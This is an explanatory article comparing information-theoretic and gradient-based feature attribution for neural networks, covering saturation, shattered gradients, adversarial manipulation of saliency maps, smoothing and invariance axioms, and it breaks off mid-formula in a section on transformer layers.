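# Measuring feature relevance in bits: information-theoretic and gradient-based attribution compared

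## What does an attribution method measure, and what is a bit of relevance?

An attribution method scores each part of an input for its relevance to a neural network's output. The parts are pixels or small regions in a photograph, and words in a sentence. People use the scores to find out what a trained network relies on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The classifier's accuracy alone would not have revealed this, but a map with high scores on the snow could.

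Most attribution methods for neural networks compute their scores from gradients of the network's output. A smaller family measures information in bits, and several of its inventors hold that this makes scores comparable across layers and networks, unlike gradient-based scores. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the two kinds of score measure.

### Outputs, feature maps and attribution maps

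An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers giving each pixel's brightness in three colours, and returns one number, called a logit, for each class. Logits can take any value. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox" give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change them. The gap between two classes' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

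A network's hidden layers lie between its input and its output. In a convolutional network, the type used in most of this field's image experiments, a hidden layer produces a stack of grids called a feature map. The numbers in each grid, or channel, measure how strongly a learned pattern is present at each position. Each position corresponds roughly to a region of the image, so a method can compute scores at a hidden layer and then enlarge them to the size of the image.

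Wang and colleagues formally define an attribution method as a function that takes a network f and an input x with d features and returns d scores. The network output being explained is normally a single number. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the logit of one chosen class. For an image input, the d scores laid out over the image form an attribution map, also called a heatmap or saliency map.

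There is no ground truth for such a map, partly because there are d unknown scores and only one prediction, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. Wang and colleagues add that "importance" has no rigorous mathematical definition. The usual intuition is causal, in that deleting an important feature should weaken the prediction. But deleting part of an image also makes the image look unnatural, and it is hard to tell which change weakened the prediction. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a railway locomotive whose map highlights the tracks. The map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network learned to recognise tracks, and inspecting the map is not enough to determine which.

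In practice, the methods' results differ a lot. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna's group of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems right about many disputes, but some properties are hard to give up under any choice of axioms. For example, a map of what a network has learned ought to change when someone replaces its weights with random ones.

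### The gradient score

The simplest possible model has two inputs and computes a weighted sum:

f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2

If w1 = 3 and w2 = 0.5, raising x1 by one unit raises the output by 3, and raising x2 by one unit raises it by 0.5. These rates are the derivatives of f and the gradient scores of the two features. A gradient score is a relevance score computed from the derivative of the output with respect to the input or to a hidden layer. Its unit is output change per unit of input, such as logits per unit of brightness for an image classifier.

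A gradient score depends on the unit of the input. If a programmer stores brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, and adjusts the weights so the model behaves as before, every gradient score grows by a factor of 255. The score is also a rate, so it doesn't measure how much a feature contributes to the output. At the input x1 = 1, x2 = 10, the first term adds 3 to the output and the second adds 5, so the second feature contributes more even though its gradient score is six times smaller. A method called Gradient × Input therefore multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which gives scores in logits.

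A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular input x0 it behaves approximately like one. The gradient scores are the weights of that local approximation:

w = ∂f/∂x, evaluated at x0

The original saliency map for images, by Simonyan's group, assigns each pixel the largest absolute value of these derivatives across the three colour channels. Other methods differentiate with respect to a hidden layer. Grad-CAM, for example, averages the derivatives over each channel of the last convolutional layer and weights the channels by these averages. In every case the derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, and the score doesn't indicate how far from x0 the approximation holds.

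### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Information theory starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where the sum runs over the values X can take. With logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits, so the fair coin has 0.69 nats. The choice of unit changes nothing of substance, as with miles and kilometres, but two published numbers are comparable only if both use the same one.

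The entropy of a continuous quantity, such as pixel brightness, can be negative. A normally distributed variable with standard deviation σ has entropy log σ + ½ log(2πe), which is 2.05 bits for σ = 1 and −1.27 bits for σ = 0.1. The entropy also depends on the unit of measurement. A length recorded in centimetres has 6.64 bits more entropy than the same length in metres, although the uncertainty about the length is the same. Some information-based relevance scores are entropies of exactly this form, so bits are not always an absolute scale of relevance.

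Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose that half of a set of pictures show cats and half show dogs, and that a classifier is right 90% of the time on each. Before seeing its output, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the animal. Afterwards 0.47 bits remain, so the output carries 0.53 bits of information about the animal. A perfect classifier's output would carry 1 bit, and random guesses would carry 0 bits. Mutual information does not depend on the unit of measurement, because a change of unit shifts both entropies equally and the shift cancels.

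KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are identical. For P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.53 bits from P to Q and 0.74 bits from Q to P. Because the two directions can give different values, it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

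The value 0.53 appeared twice because mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the distribution of one variable once the other is known and its overall distribution. In the example, a cat picture moves the odds of the two verdicts from 50:50 to 90:10, and a dog picture moves them to 10:90. Each change has a KL divergence of 0.53 bits, so the average is also 0.53 bits. Schulz and colleagues start from this form of the definition.

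Mutual information is an average, whereas an attribution map concerns a single image. If a building has a fire on one day in ten and its fire alarm is perfectly reliable, the KL divergence is 3.32 bits on a day when the alarm rings and 0.15 bits on a quiet day. The mutual information between alarm and fire is the average over all days, 0.47 bits, which doesn't describe either kind of day well. A per-image score in bits is like the single-day values, and it is much higher for a rare signal than for a common one.

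### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in *The information bottleneck method* (2000) a way to extract from a signal X only what matters for some target Y. The early applications had nothing to do with explaining neural networks; they included clustering English words by meaning and classifying documents. The idea is to build a compressed version of the signal, Z, that keeps as much information about Y as possible while keeping as little as possible about X:

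max I(Y;Z) − β·I(X;Z)

The constant β sets the penalty for each bit of information that Z retains about X. Z depends on X alone, so it cannot contain more information about the target Y than X does. This limit, I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), is called the data processing inequality. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, traces the trade-off to it.

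For example, let X be one of four equally likely pictures, showing either a cat or a dog on either grass or carpet, and let Y be the animal. If Z keeps everything, it holds 1 bit about Y and 2 bits about X, so the objective is 1 − 2β. If Z keeps only the animal, the objective is 1 − β. If Z keeps nothing, the objective is 0. For any β between 0 and 1, the best choice is to keep only the animal. When β is above 1, the best choice is to keep nothing, because each bit Z holds about X subtracts β from the objective and adds at most 1.

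The information bottleneck principle uses mutual information to measure relevance. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a survey of the method, notes that this choice seems to have been based more on intuition than on a well-posed problem in information theory, and that a connection with data compression came later. The principle is therefore a reasonable definition of "the relevant part", but other definitions are possible.

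### The claim for bits

Schulz and colleagues applied the principle to attribution in a method called Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA). It replaces activations in one hidden layer of a trained network with noise wherever the classification doesn't need them, and scores the information that must still pass through. In their opening example, a picture of monkeys, the faces receive up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree receives close to none. They claim that bits provide an "absolute frame of reference" for quantitative comparison between models, inputs and regions of an input. They also claim a guarantee that the network doesn't need regions with a score of zero, though the unmodified network may still use them.

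Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019) made a related case for language models a year earlier, in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*. They argue that mutual information has both "coherency", meaning that it gives consistent explanations across neurons, layers and models, and "generality", meaning that its definition does not restrict the network's architecture or task. Their argument for coherency relies on a proof by Kinney and Atwal that mutual information measures association without favouring relationships of a particular shape. However, they compute only an approximation of mutual information, based on how much noise can be added to each word before a hidden state changes, and the proof does not automatically apply to that approximation.

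Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding*, extend the noise-tolerance idea to images and claim that their measures allow fair comparison between layers of one network and between different networks. Both this paper and an early version of it, *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, present the measures as independent of architecture and task. Ma and colleagues criticize the earlier measure from Guan's team, which also included Quanshi Zhang. They write that it fixes no common range of variation for the features of different layers, which "significantly hurts" comparison between layers, so an entropy formula evidently does not guarantee comparability by itself.

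These scores also measure different things. IBA estimates how much information a region provides for the classification. Guan and colleagues measure how much of a word a hidden state still encodes, which they explicitly distinguish from the word's contribution to the prediction.

A gradient score has a unit, though an awkward one, and any method whose scores add up to the change in the output has scores in logits. Schulz and colleagues believe theirs is the only attribution method whose scores have units, which is too strong if taken literally. The better argument for their method is that logits are not necessarily comparable between networks. Ma and colleagues raise this problem against SHAP, a game-theoretic method that divides the output score among the features. They point out that a network with larger outputs gets larger attributions, regardless of what it has learned.

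This literature conflates two complaints about gradients: instability and dependence on architecture. A feature's score is unstable if it changes greatly when the input changes in a way that barely affects the output. An experimenter can demonstrate this by keeping the network fixed, changing the input slightly and comparing the attribution maps. A score depends on architecture if it reflects how the network was built or scaled, as well as the function it computes. Demonstrating this requires either two networks with the same behaviour but different internal structures, or a design on which the method cannot run.

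When Ma and colleagues call earlier attribution maps "unstable", they mean that the magnitudes differ from layer to layer. Guan and colleagues' main example is a gradient map in which the third layer stands out only because its weights are large. Both observations concern scale inside the network, and neither is evidence that gradients change sharply when the input changes slightly.

Each fault can occur without the other. One network can compute f(x) = 6x by tripling the input and then doubling the result, and another by doubling first and then tripling. The gradient at the input is 6 for every x in both networks, but the gradient at the hidden layer is 2 in the first and 3 in the second. The output of f(x) = 0.01·sin(100x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but in any network that computes this function, the gradient at the input swings between 1 and −1 each time x moves by about 0.03. Averaging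 the gradient over nearby inputs would reduce these swings, but it would not change the hidden-layer gradients in the first example.

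## In what sense are gradient scores numerically unstable?

Critics of gradient scores use "unstable" to describe at least four problems. Saturation means a feature has a large total effect on the output but a local gradient close to zero. Shattering means gradients at different inputs become almost uncorrelated as a network gets deeper. Adversarial sensitivity means an invisible change to an image can rearrange its attribution map without changing the output. Computational error means a program computes a method's score inaccurately. These problems have different causes, and fixing one often leaves the others.

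### Saturation and integrated gradients

Consider a model with a single feature:

f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x)

The output is 0 at x = 0 and 0.993 at x = 1, so the feature accounts for nearly all of the model's output at x = 1. The gradient is 5e^(−5x), which is 5 at x = 0 but only 0.034 at x = 1. Someone looking only at the gradient at x = 1 would conclude that the feature hardly matters. Gradient × Input gives the same 0.034, because x is 1.

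Strictly speaking, the gradient is stable here. At x = 1.01 it is 0.032, almost the same as before, and both values correctly describe how fast the output would rise if x rose slightly. But people usually want to know how much the feature contributed, which these values don't measure. Any function that flattens out has this problem, including the softmax functions inside transformers.

Integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, addresses saturation by looking at more than one point. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, give saturation as the reason for the method. The user picks a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The score of feature i is its average gradient along this line, multiplied by the feature's total change:

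IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, a baseline of 0 gives the correct score, f(1) − f(0) = 0.993. With several features, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

The score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, the score in the example falls to 0.075, because the function has already flattened out there. Sarpong and Commey say common baselines include all zeros, the average input, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image, and they list sensitivity to the baseline as a common failure of attribution methods. A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, since x_i − x′_i = 0, even if the network recognises the object by its blackness.

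### Integration error and division by small numbers

A program has to replace the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Ghorbani and colleagues take the gradient at the far end of each step. For the example function, this gives 0.77 with 10 steps, 0.91 with 30 and 0.97 with 100, against a true value of 0.993. The sum is too low because the gradient falls along the whole path and is therefore lowest at the far end of each step. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step gives 0.98 with 10 steps. This kind of error comes from the computation, and more steps or a better summation rule will remove it.

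Completeness provides a partial check. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues used 30 steps in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) and verified that the scores approximately added up to the output. However, errors in individual scores can cancel in the sum. For f(x1, x2) = e^(−5·x2) − e^(−5·x1), with both features moving from 0 to 1, the true scores are 0.993 and −0.993. Ten steps give 0.77 and −0.77. Each is 23% too small in magnitude, but they still add up to zero, as completeness requires.

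Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has a different numerical problem, which arises when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel. LRP assigns a relevance to the output neuron and passes it backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Suppose the output neuron has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 1.00 and −0.99, which total 0.01. Simple proportional division gives the two inputs scores of 100 and −99. If the first contribution drops to 0.98, the total becomes −0.01 and the scores become −98 and 99.

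A variant called ε-LRP adds a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the first pair of scores shrinks to 9.1 and −9.0, but these add up to only 0.09, so most of the original relevance is lost. In all layers but the first, Dombrowski and colleagues use the z⁺ rule, which counts only positive contributions. Each input then receives between 0% and 100% of the relevance, but the rule ignores evidence against the class.

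The explosion in the example also depends on the starting value. If the output neuron starts with its own score of 0.01 instead of 1, the small denominator cancels and the inputs get 1.00 and −0.99. This cancellation is why, as Wang and colleagues mention, ε-LRP gives the same scores as Gradient × Input, apart from a scaling factor and leaving numerical stability aside. Division by near-zero totals is therefore a fault of particular propagation rules and doesn't show that the network's function is irregular.

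### Shattering

Many networks are built from rectifiers (ReLUs), units that pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border to the next, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) examined how these jumps affect gradients in networks with random weights. Their simplest test network has one input, one output and 200 rectifiers in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, then its autocorrelation, the correlation between gradients at points a given distance apart. With one hidden layer, the gradient behaved like a random walk, so neighbouring points had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white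 noise, in which even neighbouring values are unrelated. Gradients in a 50-layer residual network, whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output, kept some correlation, whereas those in a plain network of the same depth were indistinguishable from white noise.

Balduzzi and colleagues count paths through the network to explain why gradients at different inputs become less correlated with depth. The gradient is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have similar gradients only to the extent that they activate the same paths. They assume that each input activates half the neurons in a layer and that a quarter of the neurons are active for both inputs. Half of one input's active neurons are then active for the other, so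 each layer halves the proportion of shared paths. After L layers the correlation is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 after 10 layers.

A skip connection passes its signal on for every input, so the correlation in a basic residual network falls by only a quarter per layer, to 0.06 after 10 layers. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer, slows the decay to roughly 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. At 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the designer also scales each layer's contribution down to a tenth.

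The implications for attribution maps are less clear. The analysis covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, whereas people want explanations of trained networks. The assumption about shared neurons also describes typical pairs of inputs, but two nearly identical photographs would activate nearly the same neurons. The team also compared the gradients of 256 random small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset in convolutional networks, and again found that structure disappeared with depth in plain networks and survived in residual ones. But low correlation between the gradients of different photographs is not necessarily a fault, since a good classifier may rely on different pixels in each.

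Shattering may thus plausibly contribute to noisy attribution maps, though this experiment does not demonstrate that it does. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, cite it to support the claim that training builds irregular gradients into networks, but the result is about untrained networks and does not support that claim.

### Attacks on attribution maps

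Evidence about trained networks comes from attacks on their attribution maps. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. For each one, they searched for a small change that would alter the attribution map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They typically limited the change to 8 units per pixel value, on a scale that conventionally runs from 0 to 255. The search took 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the difference between the old map and the new one. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrated the scores in a region of the attacker's choice.

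The attacks worked on plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which is related to LRP and propagates differences from a reference input. Integrated gradients was the hardest to attack. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck after the attack, but the highest scores had moved to a cloud above it.

Even randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by 8 replaced, on average, more than 70% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels for all three methods. Two unrelated maps of a 224 × 224 image would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels, so some of the original ranking survived. The change would also look smaller to a viewer than the 70% figure suggests. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mainly disturbed small areas.

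Dombrowski and colleagues achieved much finer control. Their attack takes an image x and a target map h_t, and looks for a nearby image x_adv that minimises

‖h(x_adv) − h_t‖² + γ·‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

where h is the attribution map, g is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two goals. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. In their opening example, the target is a picture of the sentence "this explanation was manipulated", and the attribution map of the altered photograph displays it.

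The main experiment tested the attack on six attribution methods: plain gradients, Gradient × Input, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. It used VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs for each method. The target was the attribution map of a second photograph. The attack worked on all six methods. Every image kept its classification, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. Three other architectures gave comparable results.

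This is worse for users than the random disturbance, because a doctor could receive a scan whose map highlights healthy tissue, with nothing unusual in the image or the diagnosis.

### Curvature

When an input moves by a small amount δ, the model's gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The more sharply the function curves, the more a small step can change the gradient. A linear model has a Hessian of zero and the same gradient everywhere, so an attacker cannot change its gradient map by perturbing the input.

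The number of inputs matters too. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a model that computes a weighted sum w·x and applies a curved function to it. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose the weights are all the same size and the weight vector has length 1. An attacker who moves every value by an invisibly small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the sum, raises it by 388ε, whereas moving each value up or down by ε at random typically changes the sum by about ε.

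However, this model explains only half of the problem. Its gradient always points along w, so an attack can scale all the scores together but cannot change their relative sizes. Ghorbani's team normalises its maps, and a normalised map of this model would not change at all. Rearranging a map requires at least two hidden units with different weights, so that a perturbation can flatten one unit's response and steepen the other's.

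Dombrowski and colleagues explain the rearrangement geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. To keep the output constant, an attacker has to move along this surface. The gradient's direction hardly changes if the surface is nearly flat, but a short move can change it completely if the surface is strongly curved, like a small ball. They prove that the change in the normalised gradient is at most the surface's greatest curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along it.

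In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite and the bound is useless. The proof therefore applies to networks that use a smooth substitute called softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/s) · log(1 + e^(sz))

For large s this is almost identical to a ReLU. A smaller s rounds off the corner, and the bound on the curvature falls in proportion to s. The bound guarantees that a gently curved function has stable gradients, but whether a strongly curved function is easy to attack has to be tested with experiments such as the ones above.

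### What smoothing repairs

SmoothGrad, by Smilkov's team, averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. This estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the function, whose value at each point is an average of the original function's values nearby. For f(x) = 0.01·sin(100x), normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 would shrink the gradient's swings from ±1 to about ±0.01.

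That figure assumes infinitely many samples. With 50, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so SmoothGrad adds a computational error of its own, and quadrupling the number of samples only halves it. SmoothGrad also does little to correct saturation. At x = 1 in the earlier example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average gradient from 0.034 to 0.038, far below the total effect of 0.993.

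Integrated gradients has roughly the opposite strengths. It corrects for saturation, and with a single feature it also resists rapid swings, because the score is the difference between two outputs. With many features, completeness constrains only the total of the scores, so an attacker can redistribute them among the pixels without changing the total. This is how the attacks on integrated gradients succeed.

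Dombrowski and colleagues propose β-smoothing, named after their symbol for s. They keep the network's weights, replace the ReLUs with softplus functions at an s of about 1, and compute the map from this altered network, while the original network still makes the predictions. For a network with one layer, they prove that β-smoothing is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples and a suitable noise distribution. It needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one of each for every sample, typically 10 to 50. Both techniques recovered the original maps from manipulated images. The smoothed maps were also considerably harder to manipulate when the attacker knew about the smoothing and targeted them directly.

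The smoothed map, however, describes a different function from the one that made the prediction. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 they had trained with softplus functions. The gradient map became almost impossible to disturb, but the altered network's accuracy fell to 10%, chance level for their ten classes, so the stable map explained very little. This result suggests checking a smoothed network's accuracy before trusting its maps, though it doesn't show that VGG-16's accuracy also collapsed at the setting Dombrowski's team used.

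### Changing the method or retraining the network

Myana and colleagues studied a weakness of integrated gradients by tracking the model's output along 200-step paths from a black image to each of 100 ImageNet photographs. On average, the output was flat at first, then changed rapidly, then reached a saturation plateau. They argue that gradient spikes where the output is flat are mostly noise, which integrated gradients includes in the scores.

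Their alternative, entropy-regularised integrated gradients (ERIG), takes the actual change in output at each step and divides it among the features using the weights

w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ)

where g_i is the gradient for feature i at that step and τ is a constant, usually set to 3. A larger τ makes the weights more even. Myana and colleagues prove that the part of the instability due to changing weights has an upper bound proportional to 1/τ, assuming that the gradient itself changes smoothly, which is not strictly true of ReLU networks. Because the weights at each step add up to 1, the scores always add up to the total change in output, however few steps the program takes.

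The weights are also always positive, so ERIG can credit a feature with part of an increase in the output even when that feature lowered the output. For f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 − 2·x2, with both features moving from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives scores of 3 and −2, while ERIG with τ = 3 gives 0.84 and 0.16.

The paper reports that ERIG is up to four orders of magnitude more stable than integrated gradients. For ResNet-101, the largest change in the map under 50 small random perturbations was 0.687 for integrated gradients and 0.000086 for ERIG, a ratio of about 8,000. But that measure depends on how large the scores are. A second measure divides the change in the map by the map's size, and its values were 30.3 and 1.07, a ratio of 28. For ViT-Base, a vision transformer, the two ratios were about 1,600 and 4. Most of the reported gain therefore seems to come from ERIG's smaller scores, though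 a real improvement remains.

SmoothGrad's ranking in the same comparison also depends on the measure. For ResNet-101, it was more stable than integrated gradients on the first measure (0.139 against 0.687) but less stable on the second (102 against 30.3).

A completely uniform map would be very stable but uninformative. Myana and colleagues report that the map can no longer distinguish between features when τ is too large. At their chosen settings, ERIG matched the best rival methods when they removed or restored pixels in order of their scores, with an average lead of 0.44%, so those settings evidently preserved the ranking of pixels.

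Mehrpanah and colleagues change the training rather than the attribution method, using a learning rate close to the largest at which training remains stable. Earlier research suggests that this steers the network towards weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that, under idealised assumptions, such networks also have lower curvature with respect to the input.

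They scaled the original and new maps to length 1 and measured the greatest distance an attacker could create between them, with a penalty for changing the output. The distance ranges from 0 for identical maps to 2 for opposite ones.

| Network and training | Sensitivity of the gradient map | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.61 ± 0.5 | 77% |
| ResNet-50, high learning rate | 0.10 ± 0.2 | 83% |
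| ViT-B/16, ordinary | 0.11 ± 0.1 | 67% |
| ViT-B/16, high learning rate | 0.07 ± 0.0 | 73% |

If the output barely changes, a value of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees between the two maps, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. Penalising large input gradients during training gave similar stability but took about four times as much computation. The spreads are wide, particularly for ResNet-50, so the average improvement is a poor guide to the result for any single image. The experiments were also small-scale, using networks trained from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the team leaves large pre-trained models to future work. The benefit did not reliably extend to maps that use a transformer's attention weights as scores. With standard softmax attention, higher learning rates made those maps more sensitive.

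### Is the method or the network at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues say that their attacks do not show gradient maps to be broken. A gradient map correctly measures the network's local sensitivity both before and after the attack, and the two maps differ because that sensitivity differs between the two inputs. On this view, the irregularity is a property of the network.

The retraining experiments support this view, because the maps became steadier when the network changed but the attribution method did not. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) also supports it, reporting that networks that resist adversarial changes to their predictions generally have gradient maps that people find easier to interpret, whether or not the resistance came from adversarial training. Much of the noise in ordinary gradient maps therefore probably reflects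 what ordinary networks compute.

The defence works only for methods that compute a true derivative. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, and LRP divides relevance by its own rules. When Dombrowski's team makes a dog's LRP map look like a cat's, the new map does not correctly represent any derivative.

Even an accurate gradient may not tell users what they want to know. In the sine example, a gradient of 1 is correct, but no change to x can move the output by more than 0.02. Someone who asks which features a prediction depends on usually has changes of a visible size in mind, and at that size this feature is irrelevant. Smoothing suits that question better, but it requires deciding what counts as a small change. With noise of standard deviation 0.005, the smoothed gradient of this function still varies between about −0.88 and 0.88, while at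 0.03 it stays within about ±0.01, and nothing in the function favors one setting over the other.

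## Why do gradient scores depend on the network's architecture?

Critics who call gradient scores architecture-dependent may mean any of three things. Two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. A method may need a new backward rule for each new type of layer. Scores from different layers or models may also be on different scales, so comparing their sizes means little. The plain gradient at the input has only the problem of scale, while modified backpropagation, which replaces the true gradient with other backward rules, can have all three.

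### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every input. They require an attribution method to give such networks identical scores, a property they call implementation invariance.

The gradient meets it by definition:

∂f/∂x_i = lim (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x)) / h, as h goes to 0

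where e_i changes feature i alone. The formula contains only the network's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs have the same gradient wherever it exists. A program computes the gradient by working back through the layers, but the chain rule guarantees the same result whatever those layers are. Gradient × Input and integrated gradients use only gradients at the input, so they also meet the requirement. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SmoothGrad and SHAP to the list.

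LRP and DeepLIFT can fail it. Sundararajan's team gives two small networks as a counterexample:

f = ReLU( ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) )

g = ReLU( ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2) )

The inner values of f and g differ only when x1 is below 1, and both outputs are then 0, so the networks are equivalent. At x1 = 3, x2 = 1, both outputs are 1. One version of LRP divides all the relevance between the inputs and gives the constant 1 no share. In f, the inputs contribute 3 and −1, which total 2, so their scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, they contribute 2 and −1, which total 1, so their scores are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

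The example shows a fault in only some LRP rules, because the failure depends on how a rule treats the constant. If the constant keeps its proportional share, LRP gives 3 and −1 in both networks, as does Gradient × Input. This is expected, since ε-LRP and Gradient × Input are equivalent in ReLU networks.

Guided Backpropagation fails differently, by giving x2 a score of zero in f for every input, because it discards the negative signal that arrives at ReLU(x2). If x2 is never negative, as with a brightness value, replacing ReLU(x2) with x2 would not change the output, but it would change the score at this input from zero to −1.

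Implementation invariance is a sensible requirement for questions about a network's behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network may have more parameters than its function needs, so training can end at either of two sets of weights with the same function, depending on the random starting point. For someone studying the mechanism inside a network, though, explanations should differ when two networks reach the same output by different computations.

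### The constant-shift example

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed only the encoding of a network's input. Their first network classified handwritten digits with brightness values from 0 to 1. The second received the same digits with values from −1 to 0, which amounts to adding a constant m = −1 to every pixel. A neuron in the first layer computes z = w·x + b, and the team compensated for the shift by changing b:

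b₂ = b₁ − w·m

The shifted network computes w·(x + m) + b₁ − w·m, which equals w·x + b₁. Its weights, hidden values and predictions are the same as the original network's, and both networks were 98.3% accurate.

Consider a model with two pixels, f(x) = 2·x1 + x2. If the first pixel is white and the second is black, then x = (1, 0) and the output is 2. After the shift, x = (0, −1), and the model adds a constant of 3, which keeps the output at 2. The gradient is (2, 1) in both cases, but Gradient × Input changes from (2, 0) to (0, −1), so the white pixel's score drops from 2 to 0.

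Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in the digit maps. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, while Gradient × Input and LRP gave different ones. Integrated gradients gave different maps when the baseline was zero, because zero is a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second. The maps were identical when the baseline was a black image.

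Strictly speaking, these networks are not functionally equivalent, since they give different outputs for the same input values. Kindermans and colleagues propose a separate axiom for this case, input invariance. They also designed a shift in the shape of a hand-drawn cat, limited to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. When Gradient × Input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline were used to explain the digit, their attributions showed the cat. The cat did not appear with PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from the covariance of the data.

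For integrated gradients, this problem comes more from the baseline than from the gradient. A user who knows the shift can apply it to the baseline too, which restores the original difference x − x′. The risk is greater when a network comes without a record of its preprocessing, and for Gradient × Input and LRP, which implicitly use zero as a reference point that the user cannot change.

### What transformer layers do to the accounting

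Software libraries supply the derivative of every standard operation, so a program can compute a true gradient for any differentiable network. LRP requires someone to decide how each type of layer divides relevance, and these rules are easy to get wrong or leave unfinished. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early LRP programs for transformers had rules only for the attention blocks and passed no relevance through the other blocks. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces the work by replacing rules for whole layers with rules for the elementary tensor operations that make up every layer.

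Convolutional networks need few such decisions. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, explain why with a property they call FullGrad-completeness:

f(x) = Σ x_i·∂f/∂x_i + Σ b_j·∂f/∂b_j

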